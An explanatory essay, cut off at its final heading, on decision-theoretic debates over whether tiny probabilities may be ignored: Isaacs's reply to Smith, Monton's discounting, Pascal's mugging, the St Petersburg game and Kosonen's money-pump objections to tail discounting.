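# Isaacs's "Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected" and the debate over fanaticism

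## Why would anyone ignore a tiny probability?

"Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected," a four-page paper by the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs published in *Mind* in 2016, responds to Nicholas J.J. Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney. Smith had proposed two years earlier that a rational person may treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The exchange belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the results are uncertain. It bears on an old puzzle about whether a minute chance of something enormously good can outweigh an ordinary good that is certain. One way to deny that it can is to ignore small probabilities.

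### Expected utility and fanaticism

Decision theorists describe an option as a prospect, meaning a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They measure how good an outcome is by a number, its utility. The expected utility of a prospect X is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o), summed over every possible outcome o.

On the standard theory, a rational agent prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected utility. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates this rule with a choice between two charities. Charity A saves one life for certain, while Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. B saves ten lives in expectation, so the rule favours it, which seems reasonable. But a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also saves ten lives in expectation, as does a 1 in 10^26 chance of saving 10^27.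 A donor who follows the rule would therefore choose even this last gamble over A, letting one person die for a chance that will almost certainly save no one.

One common defence of maximising expected utility appeals to the long run. Over many gambles, the average gain is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected utility. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, objects that this defence fails when a prize is so improbable that it will almost certainly never turn up in any number of tries the agent could make. In that case, refusing the gambles is overwhelmingly likely to be the better policy. This objection does not apply to another defence, which derives the rule from axioms about consistent preference.

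Philosophers call this troubling result fanaticism. Kosonen uses the term for the thesis that, for any probability p above zero and any finite utility u, some finite utility U is large enough that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. Anyone who maximises expected utility and places no upper limit on utility must accept this thesis, because any U greater than u/p gives the gamble a higher expected utility than the certain u.

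### The mugger and the coin

The best-known illustration is Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. For example, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes with that many layers. Yudkowsky was thinking of formal versions of Occam's razor, on which a hypothesis loses probability as its description gets longer. A number like 3↑↑↑↑3 has a very short description, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. He worried about an AI that would calculate the expected value and act on it. He wondered whether he himself ignored small enough probabilities, and left the problem open.

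Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) uses more modest figures for the case. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day, and gives a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion that the mugger both has magic powers and will keep his promise. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Because these quantities are all finite, Pascal cannot reject the deal by distrusting infinities.

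The St Petersburg game is much older, and does involve an infinite sum. Someone flips a fair coin until it first lands heads, and if that happens on flip n the player wins 2^n dollars. The probability of that outcome is 1/2^n, so each possible outcome adds exactly one dollar to the expected value:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

The sum grows without limit. An agent who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite price to play, even though the game pays $4 or less three times in four. Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713 using a die. Gabriel Cramer, who replaced the die with a coin in 1728, remarked that no sensible person would pay even 20 ducats to play.

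Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, replied that extra money matters less the more of it a person has. This makes the game's value finite, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, modern decision theorists consider the solution too narrow. One can always raise the prizes enough to offset the diminishing value of money. The modern version of the game pays 2^n units of utility instead of money.

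### Three centuries of thresholds

Nicolaus Bernoulli was not satisfied with his cousin's answer either. In letters reproduced in Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, he traced the problem to the probabilities. He thought sensible people decline to pay 20 ducats because they regard a large win as impossible, not because they would have no use for the money. The idea came from his uncle James Bernoulli, who called an event morally certain if its probability is so close to certainty that nobody can perceive the difference, and morally impossible if its probability is no greater than that difference. Nicolaus proposed treating probabilities of 1/64 and below as zero. The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert suggested a threshold of 1/128.

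In 1777 the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon observed that a healthy man of fifty-six gives no thought to dying within the next twenty-four hours, although the mortality tables of the day put the chance at about 1 in 10,000. If people can disregard death at those odds, Buffon argued, they can disregard anything equally unlikely. He thought a chance of 1 in 1,000 was small enough to disregard when only money was at stake, because money stirs weaker feelings than death. Daniel Bernoulli liked the principle but proposed a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000. Later writers credit the Marquis de Condorcet with a threshold of 1 in 144,768, though Neugebauer counts him among the critics of setting small probabilities to zero.

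A discounting threshold is the probability below which an agent ignores a possibility. In the St Petersburg game, an agent using Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 counts the 1 in 8,192 chance that the first heads comes on flip 13 but ignores the 1 in 16,384 chance that it comes on flip 14. Thirteen outcomes remain, and each adds a dollar, so the game is worth about $13. The same arithmetic gives a price for every other threshold.

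| Proposed by | Threshold | Outcomes that count | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli | 1 in 64 | 5 | $5 |
| D'Alembert | 1 in 128 | 6 | $6 |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 13 | $13 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | 16 | $16 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | 17 | $17 |
| Bradley Monton (2019) | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | 50 | $50 |

A sensible person might consider paying any of these prices, which is much of the appeal of ignoring tiny probabilities. The prices also hardly depend on the threshold, since halving it adds only a dollar or so. The probabilities in the first and last rows differ by a factor of about thirty trillion, but the prices differ only by a factor of ten.

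Still, giving reasonable prices isn't enough to justify a rule. Buffon infers what people ought to ignore from what they do ignore, which works only if everyday reactions to risk are rational. In experiments, Neugebauer asked people what they would pay for versions of the game that stopped after different numbers of tosses, and found that allowing more than six tails in a row made no difference to their offers. This is decent evidence that people neglect outcomes with a probability of 1/64 or less, but it also leaves open whether they are right to do so.

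### Nicholas J.J. Smith's proposal

The modern argument for ignoring small probabilities began with a different game. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, the coin again lands heads for the first time on flip n. If n is odd, the player wins 2^n/n units of utility, and if n is even the player loses 2^n/n. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − ...

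When the terms are added in this order, their sum approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. In another order, it approaches half of that, and a theorem of Riemann's shows that for any total, some order of the terms will produce it. Nothing about the game favours one order over another. If someone wrote each payoff on a card, dropped the cards and picked them up in a different order, the game would be the same. So the Pasadena game has no expected utility, whereas the St Petersburg game has an absurdly high one.

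Nicholas J.J. Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argued that rationality does not require anyone to take account of outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. In his method, Truncation, the agent discards outcomes below a threshold and raises the remaining probabilities proportionally so that they add up to one. This leaves the Pasadena game with a finite list of terms, which has the same total in any order. With Buffon's threshold there are thirteen terms and the game is worth about 0.73. A slightly higher threshold that removed the thirteenth term would lower the value to about 0.65. Two people who agree about every outcome and probability can therefore value the game differently if they use different thresholds. Smith accepted this as a limited departure from the principle that outcomes and probabilities determine a gamble's value.

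Smith argued that no practical norm can demand infinite precision, so a norm that mentions an exact value must allow some tolerance around it. Decision theory already allows an agent to ignore outcomes of probability zero, and with this tolerance "zero" means "zero, or near enough for present purposes". How near depends on the case. Smith's principle is that for each lottery in each decision an agent faces, there is some positive threshold such that the agent need not consider outcomes with probabilities below it. He did not claim that one threshold works for every lottery. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, so a universal threshold above that figure would have the agent ignore every possible result of the shuffle.

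Smith's principle permits people to ignore tiny probabilities but doesn't require them to. Someone who counts every outcome of the St Petersburg game, and so pays a fortune to play it, does nothing irrational under this principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia article makes this point, and it seems right. It is easier to show that people may ignore tiny probabilities than that they must, but only the stronger claim rules out paying a fortune to play.

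In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) makes the stronger claim that agents should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the utilities attached to them, and then maximise expected utility with the probabilities that remain. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who wrote in 1714 that such cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero", according to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*. Monton argues more from how people's lives go than from precision. Someone who maximises expected utility in the St Petersburg game or against Pascal's mugger will, with high probability, end up needlessly poor or close to death.

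A case by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which Kosonen's essay retells, illustrates what he means. A woman has one year left to live. The devil offers her ten happy years with probability 0.999, and otherwise immediate death. She accepts. He then offers her a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, and keeps making new offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade raises her expected years of life almost tenfold. After about 50,000 trades, her chance of surviving is below 1 in 10^21, and she dies almost at once.

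### Where to draw the line

Discounting stops the trades only when the next one would take the probability below the threshold. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the woman accepts 9,205 offers and turns down the next. By then she has given up a certain year of life for about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a longer one, and she will still almost certainly die at once. With Monton's threshold, she accepts roughly 35,000 trades.

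The same thing happens with any threshold, as long as utility has no upper limit. However large a sure good is, the agent will prefer a gamble with a probability just above the threshold if the prize is large enough. On Buffon's figure, a 1 in 9,999 chance of saving 10,000 people is better than saving one person for certain, while a 1 in 10,001 chance of saving everyone who will ever live is worth nothing. Strictly speaking, the discounter avoids fanaticism, because fanaticism is a thesis about every probability, however small. Whether she avoids what people found objectionable in it depends on how low the threshold is.

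Bostrom's dialogue is an awkward test for Monton's threshold. Pascal first puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers at 1 in a quadrillion, then lowers the figure to 1 in 10 quadrillion when asked whether the mugger would also keep his word. Monton's threshold falls between the two, so Pascal keeps his wallet only if he doubts the mugger's honesty. It is hard to believe that this doubt is what makes paying a mistake.

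Pruss (2017) agrees that rationality requires discounting tiny chances, but admits that he does not know where the threshold should be. An hour in an uncomfortable chair is clearly worth a 45% chance of a thousand years of bliss, but may not be worth a 1 in 10^1000 chance of any finite stretch of it. Expected utility theory settles every case in between by multiplying probability by value, and anyone who abandons it needs another way to settle them.

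Defenders can reply that the threshold need not be sharp, or the same for everyone. Nicolaus Bernoulli conceded in 1728 that the limits of these small probabilities "are not precise", and Smith lets the threshold vary with the agent and the lottery. This is a fair answer to the complaint that any particular number is arbitrary, since many useful distinctions have blurred edges and people differ in how much risk they will tolerate. It is a much weaker answer to the case of the woman on her deathbed. However blurred her threshold, some probabilities clearly count for her, and even at the lowest of these, a big enough prize still outweighs the low odds. Cibinel (2023) argues that a threshold that shifts with context does not help either, because the agent ends up with verdicts much like the fanatic's or with circular preferences.

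If the threshold is set high enough that only chances worth taking seriously count, the agent starts to ignore ordinary dangers. Buffon's man of fifty-six, who disregards a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying today, can do the same tomorrow, and over a year at that rate his chance of dying is about 3.5%. Smith's flexible threshold was supposed to prevent anyone from ignoring a large risk by dividing it into small ones. Isaacs challenged this part of Smith's view, arguing that permission to neglect small probabilities becomes permission to run very high risks for very small rewards.

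## What did Isaacs argue, and does judging choices together answer him?

Isaacs reaches this conclusion by adding up small risks. If someone may ignore one tiny risk, they may apparently ignore another just like it, and so on until the ignored risks together make disaster nearly certain. Isaacs argues that Smith can avoid this result only by giving up dominance reasoning, the principle that one option is better than another if it turns out better however things go.

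### A lottery with two million tickets

An invented example shows how the risks build up. A lottery has two million tickets, and exactly one will come up. An agent ignores every probability below 1 in a million. For each ticket, someone offers her a cent before the draw, on the condition that she dies if that ticket comes up. Each ticket has a 1 in 2 million chance, which is half her threshold, so each offer looks to her like a free cent. She accepts them all and collects $20,000, but she is certain to die because one ticket has to come up.

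The payment can be as small as one likes. At a hundredth of a cent per ticket, she would die in exchange for a total of $200. By contrast, an agent who maximises expected utility would refuse a cent per ticket unless she valued her life at $20,000 or less. If she valued it at $10 million, she would want at least $5 per ticket.

The reasoning that leads the first agent to her death has four steps:

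1. She may ignore any outcome with a probability below her threshold.
2. Each offer kills her only in an outcome with a probability below the threshold, and leaves her a cent richer in every other outcome.
3. If accepting is better than refusing in every outcome she takes into account, she may accept.
4. If she may accept each offer on its own, she may accept them all.

Step 3 uses dominance reasoning. Dominance favours accepting only if she ignores the fatal ticket, because she is worse off dead than alive without the cent. Once she ignores that ticket, she no longer has to weigh a cent against her life, so any payment is enough, however small. If Smith insisted that she must still refuse, he would be allowing her to ignore an outcome while forbidding her to choose an option that is better in all the others, and it is hard to see what the permission to ignore would amount to.

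Since Smith offers only a permission, his view allows someone to turn down every offer, but the trouble is that it also allows them to accept every offer. Monton is in a worse position, because if his stricter rule applied to each offer separately, turning down even one cent would be a mistake.

### Smith's flexible threshold

The lottery is a problem for anyone with a fixed threshold of 1 in a million. It isn't yet a problem for Smith, whose principle requires only that each lottery have some positive threshold. With two million tickets, a threshold of 1 in 3 million satisfies that principle and excludes no outcome. The same is possible for any finite lottery, since the threshold can be set below the probability of the least likely outcome.

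To apply to Smith's view, the argument needs lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, such as flipping a coin until it lands heads. Any positive threshold leaves out some outcomes of this game. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. She earns a cent each time she plays, but dies if the first heads comes after flip 14. The chance of that is 1 in 16,384, so she ignores it and plays. Her chance of surviving 75,000 games is about 1%, and if she survives she will have $750. With a lower threshold, it would take more games for her risk of death to get this high.

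Smith could respond that the threshold may fall from one game to the next. If the agent halves the chance she is willing to ignore each time she plays, the chances she ignores add up to less than twice the first, however many games she plays. But the games are identical, so her only reason for being stricter in the second is that she has already played the first. A threshold that falls in this way is therefore a method of judging the choices together.

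Smith's reply to Isaacs, *Infinite Decisions and Rationally Negligible Probabilities* (2016), also discusses whether infinite decisions are legitimate. If they are not, he can confine himself to finite lotteries, where his principle commits him to very little. But Pascal's choice in Bostrom's dialogue is also finite. Since the principle need not exclude anything from a finite lottery, it does not guarantee that Pascal may keep his wallet.

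### Which discounting rules are vulnerable?

The argument is most damaging to rules that count only the risk each choice adds. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, gives an example with a deliberately high threshold. Someone has a million dollars for certain, and ignores any change of five percentage points or less in her chance of getting it. She trades it for a 95% chance of the million plus a sure $50, then trades that for a 90% chance of the million plus a sure $100, because at each step she notices only the extra $50. In total she gives up a 10% chance of a million dollars, worth $100,000 in expectation, for $100. She would have refused to make both trades at once. Barrett leans towards this kind of rule anyway, because he finds its verdicts in other cases more intuitive.

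Other rules apply to the agent's whole situation, including the bargains she has already made. Under one such rule, the agent in the two-million-ticket lottery accepts a single offer, which gives her a 1 in 2 million chance of dying in the draw. A second offer would raise the chance to 1 in a million, which she cannot ignore, so she declines it. If she also counts her ordinary risk of dying that day, which is above 1 in a million for most adults, she cannot ignore even the first offer's risk.

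This protection depends on treating death as one outcome. If dying because of ticket 17 and dying because of ticket 18 count as different outcomes, the probability of each stays below the threshold however many offers she accepts. According to Barrett, most recent versions of discounting avoid the problem by discounting tiny probabilities of very high or very low values, instead of tiny probabilities of particular outcomes.

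Looking at the whole situation works less well when the risks come one after another. Suppose the agent faces a new lottery after each draw, with one fatal ticket in two million each time. Once she has survived a draw, that danger is no longer part of her situation. She again faces a 1 in 2 million risk, and if she can ignore it once, she can ignore it every time. Over two million draws, her chance of being killed is about 63%.

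### Judging similar choices together

Smith and Monton reply that the agent should assess relevantly similar choices together. Accepting all two million offers means certain death for $20,000, and a discounter has no reason to do that. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay defending Monton's view, applies the idea to seatbelts. The risk of dying in a car is about 1 in 500 million per mile, 1 in a million per 500 miles, and 1 in 100 over a lifetime of driving. Someone who may never find the risk of a single mile worth acting on therefore has good reason to wear a seatbelt when deciding about driving in general.

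This is a sensible way to think about driving, and it suits Monton's concern with how a person's life is likely to go. It would be odd to have that concern and then assess each risk as though it were the only one she faces.

However, judging the choices together reduces the problem but does not remove it. An agent with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 could accept 1,999 of the two million offers and stay just below it, taking almost a 1 in 1,000 chance of death for $19.99. She no longer runs an arbitrarily high risk, but she will still run any risk up to her threshold for very little money. Her total risk also depends on how many separate groups of choices she recognises, since the threshold applies to each group separately.

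Monton doesn't explain how to assess choices collectively, so it is unclear which ones belong in a group. Two million offers tied to one lottery plainly belong together. But suppose each offer involves a different danger, such as a lightning strike, a falling roof tile or a poisonous mushroom. The total risk may be just as high, so there is just as much reason to add the risks up. Yet these choices have little in common except that each trades a tiny risk of death for a small benefit, as do many everyday choices. If all of these choices belong in one group, their combined risk of death is far from negligible, and the agent has to count every part of it.

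Grouping enough choices together therefore removes the effect of discounting. The seatbelt essay concedes that combining everything before discounting amounts to taking expected values. Zhao defends that result in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, arguing that all but the most risk-averse agents who think about a large enough series of decisions would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time.

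A discounter can answer that judging choices in broad groups makes everyday dangers count again but not the offer from Pascal's mugger, because nobody meets enough muggers. At odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion each, even a billion muggers would give Pascal only a 1 in 10 million chance of a payout. This is a good answer for someone with a threshold of 1 in a million, but it doesn't work for Monton, whose threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. If Pascal expected to meet six such muggers in his life, their combined chance would exceed that threshold, and he would have to hand over his wallet every time.

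### Offers nobody saw coming

The agent may also not know that she is facing a series of offers. She may accept one, thinking it is the last, and then get another. Kosonen considers whether discounters could handle repeated choices by being resolute, which means keeping to a plan as long as nothing unexpected has happened. The agent could plan to count every tiny risk throughout the series. But this plan doesn't cover offers she had no reason to expect, and Kosonen also argues that combining resolute choice with discounting leads to untenable results.

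*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests keeping a running total. The agent adds each new change in probability to those she has already ignored, and starts counting them once the sum reaches her threshold. This deals with surprise offers while the earlier risks are still pending. But if she has already survived those risks, it makes her more cautious because of dangers that no longer exist. Two people facing the same offer and the same future would have to respond differently because one had taken more risks in the past.

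A reader's comment on the essay proposes a simpler explanation of why people should wear seatbelts. Someone who talks herself out of wearing one today can use the same reasoning tomorrow, so today's decision affects later ones, and the accumulated risk is partly a consequence of what she does now. If this is right, ordinary attention to consequences explains why she should wear a seatbelt, without a special principle about grouping choices.

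But this explanation works only if one choice influences the others. Suppose the agent in the lottery knows that she will accept all the other offers whatever she does about this one. Accepting it adds just 1 in 2 million to her chance of death, so she neglects the risk as before. Knowing what she will do later doesn't help her if she still judges each added risk separately.

Smith and Monton therefore need a further principle that requires an agent to judge a choice as part of a group even when it doesn't affect the rest of the group. They also need to say which choices form a group. Neither follows from the idea that tiny probabilities are negligible. Even with both, judging choices in groups would not answer a separate money pump that works by mixing gambles.

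How much this problem matters in practice depends on the threshold. Buffon's is 1 in 10,000, and someone who took a risk of death just below that every day would have about an even chance of dying within nineteen years. Monton's is so low that someone who took a risk just below it every second for eighty years would face a total risk of only about 1 in 800,000. He could fairly say that no one will ever face the problem Isaacs describes. But Kosonen holds that true principles of rationality should apply in hypothetical cases too, and Monton can't easily disagree, because his own argument in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* draws on the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugger, which are no more realistic.

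### Risks spread over many people

Judging choices together doesn't help when a single choice spreads a risk over many people. In one of Kosonen's cases, someone celebrates by firing a gun into the air in a crowded area, and everyone feels a few seconds of excitement. The chance that the falling bullet will hit any particular person is negligible, but it will probably hit someone. In a crowd of 10,000 with a 90% chance of an injury, for instance, each person's risk would be 9 in 100,000, just below Buffon's threshold.

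The case shows a conflict between discounting small probabilities and Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for some. For each bystander, a discounter ignores the small chance of being shot and counts only the excitement, so she must say that the shot is better for each person. Ex Ante Pareto then implies that firing is better overall. Yet for the crowd as a whole, a serious injury is likely, and a few seconds of excitement do not make up for it. Kosonen concludes that anyone who discounts small probabilities must reject Ex Ante Pareto to avoid permitting arbitrarily severe harms for little or no benefit.

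In *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (2021), Kosonen uses this conflict to respond to Jacob Nebel's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Nebel infers what is better overall from what is better for each person, and Ex Ante Pareto is supposed to justify that step.

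Kosonen imagines many couples who can each either have a child with a mediocre life for certain, or take a gamble that has a tiny chance of giving them a child with an excellent life and otherwise leaves them with no child. If the choices are judged separately, each couple should ignore the tiny chance and choose the mediocre life. But as more couples gamble, at least one excellent life becomes more likely, until one more couple brings the probability up to the threshold where it can no longer be ignored. If the excellent life is good enough, it is then better overall for all of them to gamble, even though the mediocre life is still better for each child. Kosonen thinks parents may still put their own child first, and she accepts this mismatch as a drawback of discounting.

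Giving up Ex Ante Pareto is a serious drawback. An expected utility maximiser who counts the bullet at its full probability can condemn the shot and keep the principle, because a 9 in 100,000 chance of a serious injury easily outweighs a moment's excitement, which makes the shot worse for every bystander. The discounter can condemn the shot only by saying that something better for everyone in the crowd is worse overall, and it counts as better for them only because she has ignored the bullet. A very low threshold would at least stop such cases from arising in practice. With Monton's, even if everyone on Earth faced a risk just below the threshold, the chance of anyone being hit would be only about 1 in 250,000.

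## Can a better rule for ignoring small probabilities escape the problem?

Some of these difficulties come from a crude rule that ignores every outcome whose probability is below a threshold. Kosonen starts with this rule and repairs it one fault at a time. The best version she reaches, tail discounting, avoids most of the earlier faults, but a trader who knows that someone uses it can still take that person's money.

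### When every outcome is unlikely

In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) describes a game in which someone picks a whole number at random between −1 and some large number N, and the player receives that many dollars. Suppose N is 9,998 and the player ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000. She can lose at most a dollar, and on average she wins almost $5,000. But each of the 10,000 possible results has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so she ignores all of them and has nothing left to base a decision on.

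One remedy is to treat two outcomes as the same if the agent doesn't care which she gets. This makes every death in the two-million-ticket lottery a single outcome, but it doesn't help Pruss's player, who would rather have $500 than $499. She could lower her threshold until some results count, as Nicholas J.J. Smith's principle allows. But Kosonen points out that this fails for a dart thrown at a board on which every point gives a different utility. The probability of hitting any exact point is zero, so no positive threshold is low enough. Kosonen grants that such cases may be rare in practice.

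The simple rule also violates statewise dominance, a stronger form of the dominance principle on which one option is better than another if it is better in some possible state and at least as good in the rest. For example, the rule gives an agent no reason to accept a free ticket whose chance of winning is below her threshold.

| | Ticket wins (below the threshold) | Ticket loses |
|---|---|---|
| Take the ticket | $1,000,000 | $0 |
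| Refuse it | $0 | $0 |

She ignores the first column, so she sees no difference between taking the ticket and refusing it. Monton proposes adding dominance as a separate principle. He also argues that the violation should not count against discounting, because expected utility theory has the same fault when a possible state has probability zero. The comparison supports his argument only slightly, because a prize with zero probability adds nothing to expected utility, whereas a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million dollars adds $100.

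### Tiebreakers and unlikely states

The agent could instead use the outcomes she ignores to break ties. She would then take the free ticket, since the two options are otherwise equal. But Kosonen shows that she can still choose a dominated option. In this example the threshold is 3%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple.

| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
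| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Option B is better in the second column and the same everywhere else. But the agent ignores the $100 prizes, which have a total probability of 1% under A and 2% under B, and scales up the other probabilities so that they sum to 1. A then has a 50/99 chance of $10, worth about $5.05, and B has a 49/98 chance of $10, worth exactly $5, so she chooses A. Raising a prize from $10 to $100 lowers B's calculated value because the larger prize is too unlikely to count.

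Using small probabilities only to break ties is also hard to justify in principle. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* describes an agent choosing between two free devices for averting a disaster, one with a 1 in 1 billion chance of working and the other with a 1 in 2 billion chance. She should obviously take the first. If the difference between these probabilities matters when the devices are free, it is unclear why the probabilities should stop mattering when she has to pay.

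Another repair is to ignore unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes. In the table above, the agent then ignores the two middle columns for both options, finds that A and B are tied, and correctly chooses B. But she needs a way to divide the world into states, and if she divides it according to the options she is comparing, her preferences can be circular. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and she ignores states with a probability below 2%.

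| Number picked | 1 | 2 | 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Option C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When she compares A and B, the numbers 1 and 2 make the same difference, so they form a single state with a probability of 2%. She counts it and prefers A, because A is worth $20 and B is worth $10. When she compares B and C, C does better only on the number 1. She ignores that state and prefers B. When she compares C and A, the numbers 1 and 2 give different results, so they are separate states of 1% each. She ignores both and prefers C, which pays a dollar in the remaining cases. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

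She could avoid this circle by dividing the world into states once for all three options. But she would then choose B when all three are available and A when C is not, even though she would never pick C. Comparing each option separately with doing nothing doesn't work either, because it brings back the mistake about the $10 and $100 prizes.

### Cutting off the tails

Tail discounting avoids these faults by taking into account how good the outcomes are. The agent orders them from worst to best, cuts off a small slice of probability at each end, and calculates the expected utility of what remains. If two options tie, she compares them without any cutting. In the case with the $10 and $100 prizes, cutting 3% from each end makes both options worth about $5.11, and the tiebreaker correctly favours B.

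Pruss proposes a similar rule. The agent splits her threshold between the two ends of the range of outcomes and moves extreme values inwards instead of removing them. With a total threshold of 1 in 1,000, she raises the five lowest prizes in his number game and lowers the five highest, which leaves the average unchanged. He also suggests applying the rule to whole policies, so that small chances count if they come up often enough.

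One weakness of tail discounting is that the outcomes an agent ignores depend on what else might happen to her. Suppose Pascal gives himself a 1 in 100 chance of going to heaven. The mugger's thousand quadrillion happy days are then outside the tail he ignores, because he already has a non-negligible chance of something at least as good. Kosonen notes that tail discounting can require him to pay here. He could avoid paying by counting only gains and losses compared with his existing prospects. But she argues that such a rule must sometimes violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level.

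### How a draw reverses a preference

Even without this complication, tail discounting violates Independence, the axiom that if X is better than Y, a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y when the rest of the prospect is identical. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues that violating Independence leaves discounters open to exploitation.

Suppose an agent ignores the best and worst outcomes of any gamble, up to a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each end, and values every dollar equally. She can have $1,000 for certain or a gamble with a 1 in 500 chance of $10 million. Ignoring the top 1 in 1,000 halves the gamble's chance of winning, but it is still worth about $10,000 to her, so she prefers it. Now suppose she has only a 1 in 10 chance of getting the option she chooses, and otherwise gets nothing. The probability of winning $10 million falls to 1 in 5,000,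 which is entirely within the top 1 in 1,000 that she ignores.

| | Offered outright | Offered if a 1-in-10 draw comes up |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | about $99 |
| 1 in 500 chance of $10 million | about $10,000 | $0 |

Her preference has reversed, even though the draw reduces both chances by the same factor. For someone who maximises expected utility, the long shot is worth twenty times as much as the $1,000 with or without the draw.

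A trader can turn this reversal into a money pump:

1. The agent starts with a ticket that pays $1,000 if the 1-in-10 draw comes up. She knows that if it does, the trader will offer to exchange her $1,000 for the long shot.
2. Before the draw, the trader offers to replace her ticket with an identical one that doesn't come with the later exchange. He charges $10.
3. She thinks ahead. If she refuses and the draw comes up, she will prefer the long shot and accept the exchange. Refusing now therefore gives her a 1 in 5,000 chance of $10 million, which she values at nothing.
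4. The replacement ticket is worth about $89 to her after the fee, so she buys it.

She could have kept her original ticket for free by refusing both trades. Whatever happens in the draw, she ends up $10 poorer than if she had refused, because she paid to remove a choice she would otherwise have had.

She might object that she could never really have kept the original ticket, since she knew she would accept the exchange. Kosonen answers that the argument is an objection to her preferences. She can't defend those preferences by saying that, given them, she had no better option.

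Nicholas J.J. Smith and Monton replied to Isaacs that similar choices should be judged together. That doesn't help here, because the money pump involves only one long shot, and its probability at the start is 1 in 5,000 however she groups her choices. Judging the two trades together would show her that the best plan is to refuse both. But once the draw comes up, she has a 1 in 500 chance of $10 million, which is large enough to count, so she will want to abandon the plan.

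### Sticking to a plan

A resolute agent would carry out the plan anyway, refusing the first trade and then keeping her $1,000 if the draw came up. This seems acceptable, since many people would prefer a certain $1,000 to a 1 in 500 chance of $10 million. Some philosophers who reject Independence for other reasons also rely on resolute choice to avoid money pumps.

Kosonen argues that discounters can't rely on being resolute, because sticking to a plan can be disastrous when the ignored outcome is a loss. In her example, the agent ignores the best 1% and the worst 1% of outcomes, measured by probability. She will receive $1 unless a 1-in-50 draw comes up, in which case she must either take nothing or toss a coin to win $1 or lose $1 million. Before the draw, planning to toss the coin gives her a 1-in-100 chance of losing the million, which she ignores, so she values the plan as a certain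 dollar. She values planning to refuse the toss at only about 99 cents, because of the 2% chance of getting nothing. She therefore plans to toss the coin. If the draw comes up and she is resolute, she goes through with it, taking an even chance of losing a million dollars to win one.

The loss could be any size, and the coin could be replaced by a gamble that she is almost certain to lose. The problem also doesn't depend on her being resolute. If she could commit herself before the draw, then under tail discounting she should commit to tossing the coin without finding out whether the draw had come up. A discounter can reply that this commitment amounts to accepting a 1 in 100 chance of a large loss, so calling it irrational assumes that discounting is wrong. Kosonen acknowledges this reply. It has some force, but it leaves the discounter endorsing a plan that she would reject in the only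 circumstances where it matters.

The other solutions Kosonen considers also fail. An agent who takes whichever trade looks best at each step, without thinking ahead, would refuse the $10 fee and escape this pump. But a trader could start her with the long shot that depends on the draw, charge her $10 to swap it for the ticket, and then swap the $1,000 back for the long shot if the draw came up. A rule against paying for something she could keep for free would also stop the original pump. But in a version with three options, she would pay $20 for a ticket that was available for $10, because the cheaper ticket comes with a later exchange she knows she would accept. A stricter rule against paying more than necessary for the same ticket would prevent that, but the trader could get around it by slightly changing the odds on one of the tickets so that the tickets were no longer identical.

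Kosonen gives a second money pump for rules with a sharp cut-off. If an agent ignores a 0.0999% chance of a vast prize but counts a 0.1% chance in full, she will pay a large amount to raise her chance from 0.0999% to 0.1%. Kosonen considers this less serious, because the agent at least gets something for her money. Giving less weight to probabilities just above the cut-off would reduce the amount she would pay, but a larger prize could make up for the reduction.

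### Fanatical verdicts or circular preferences

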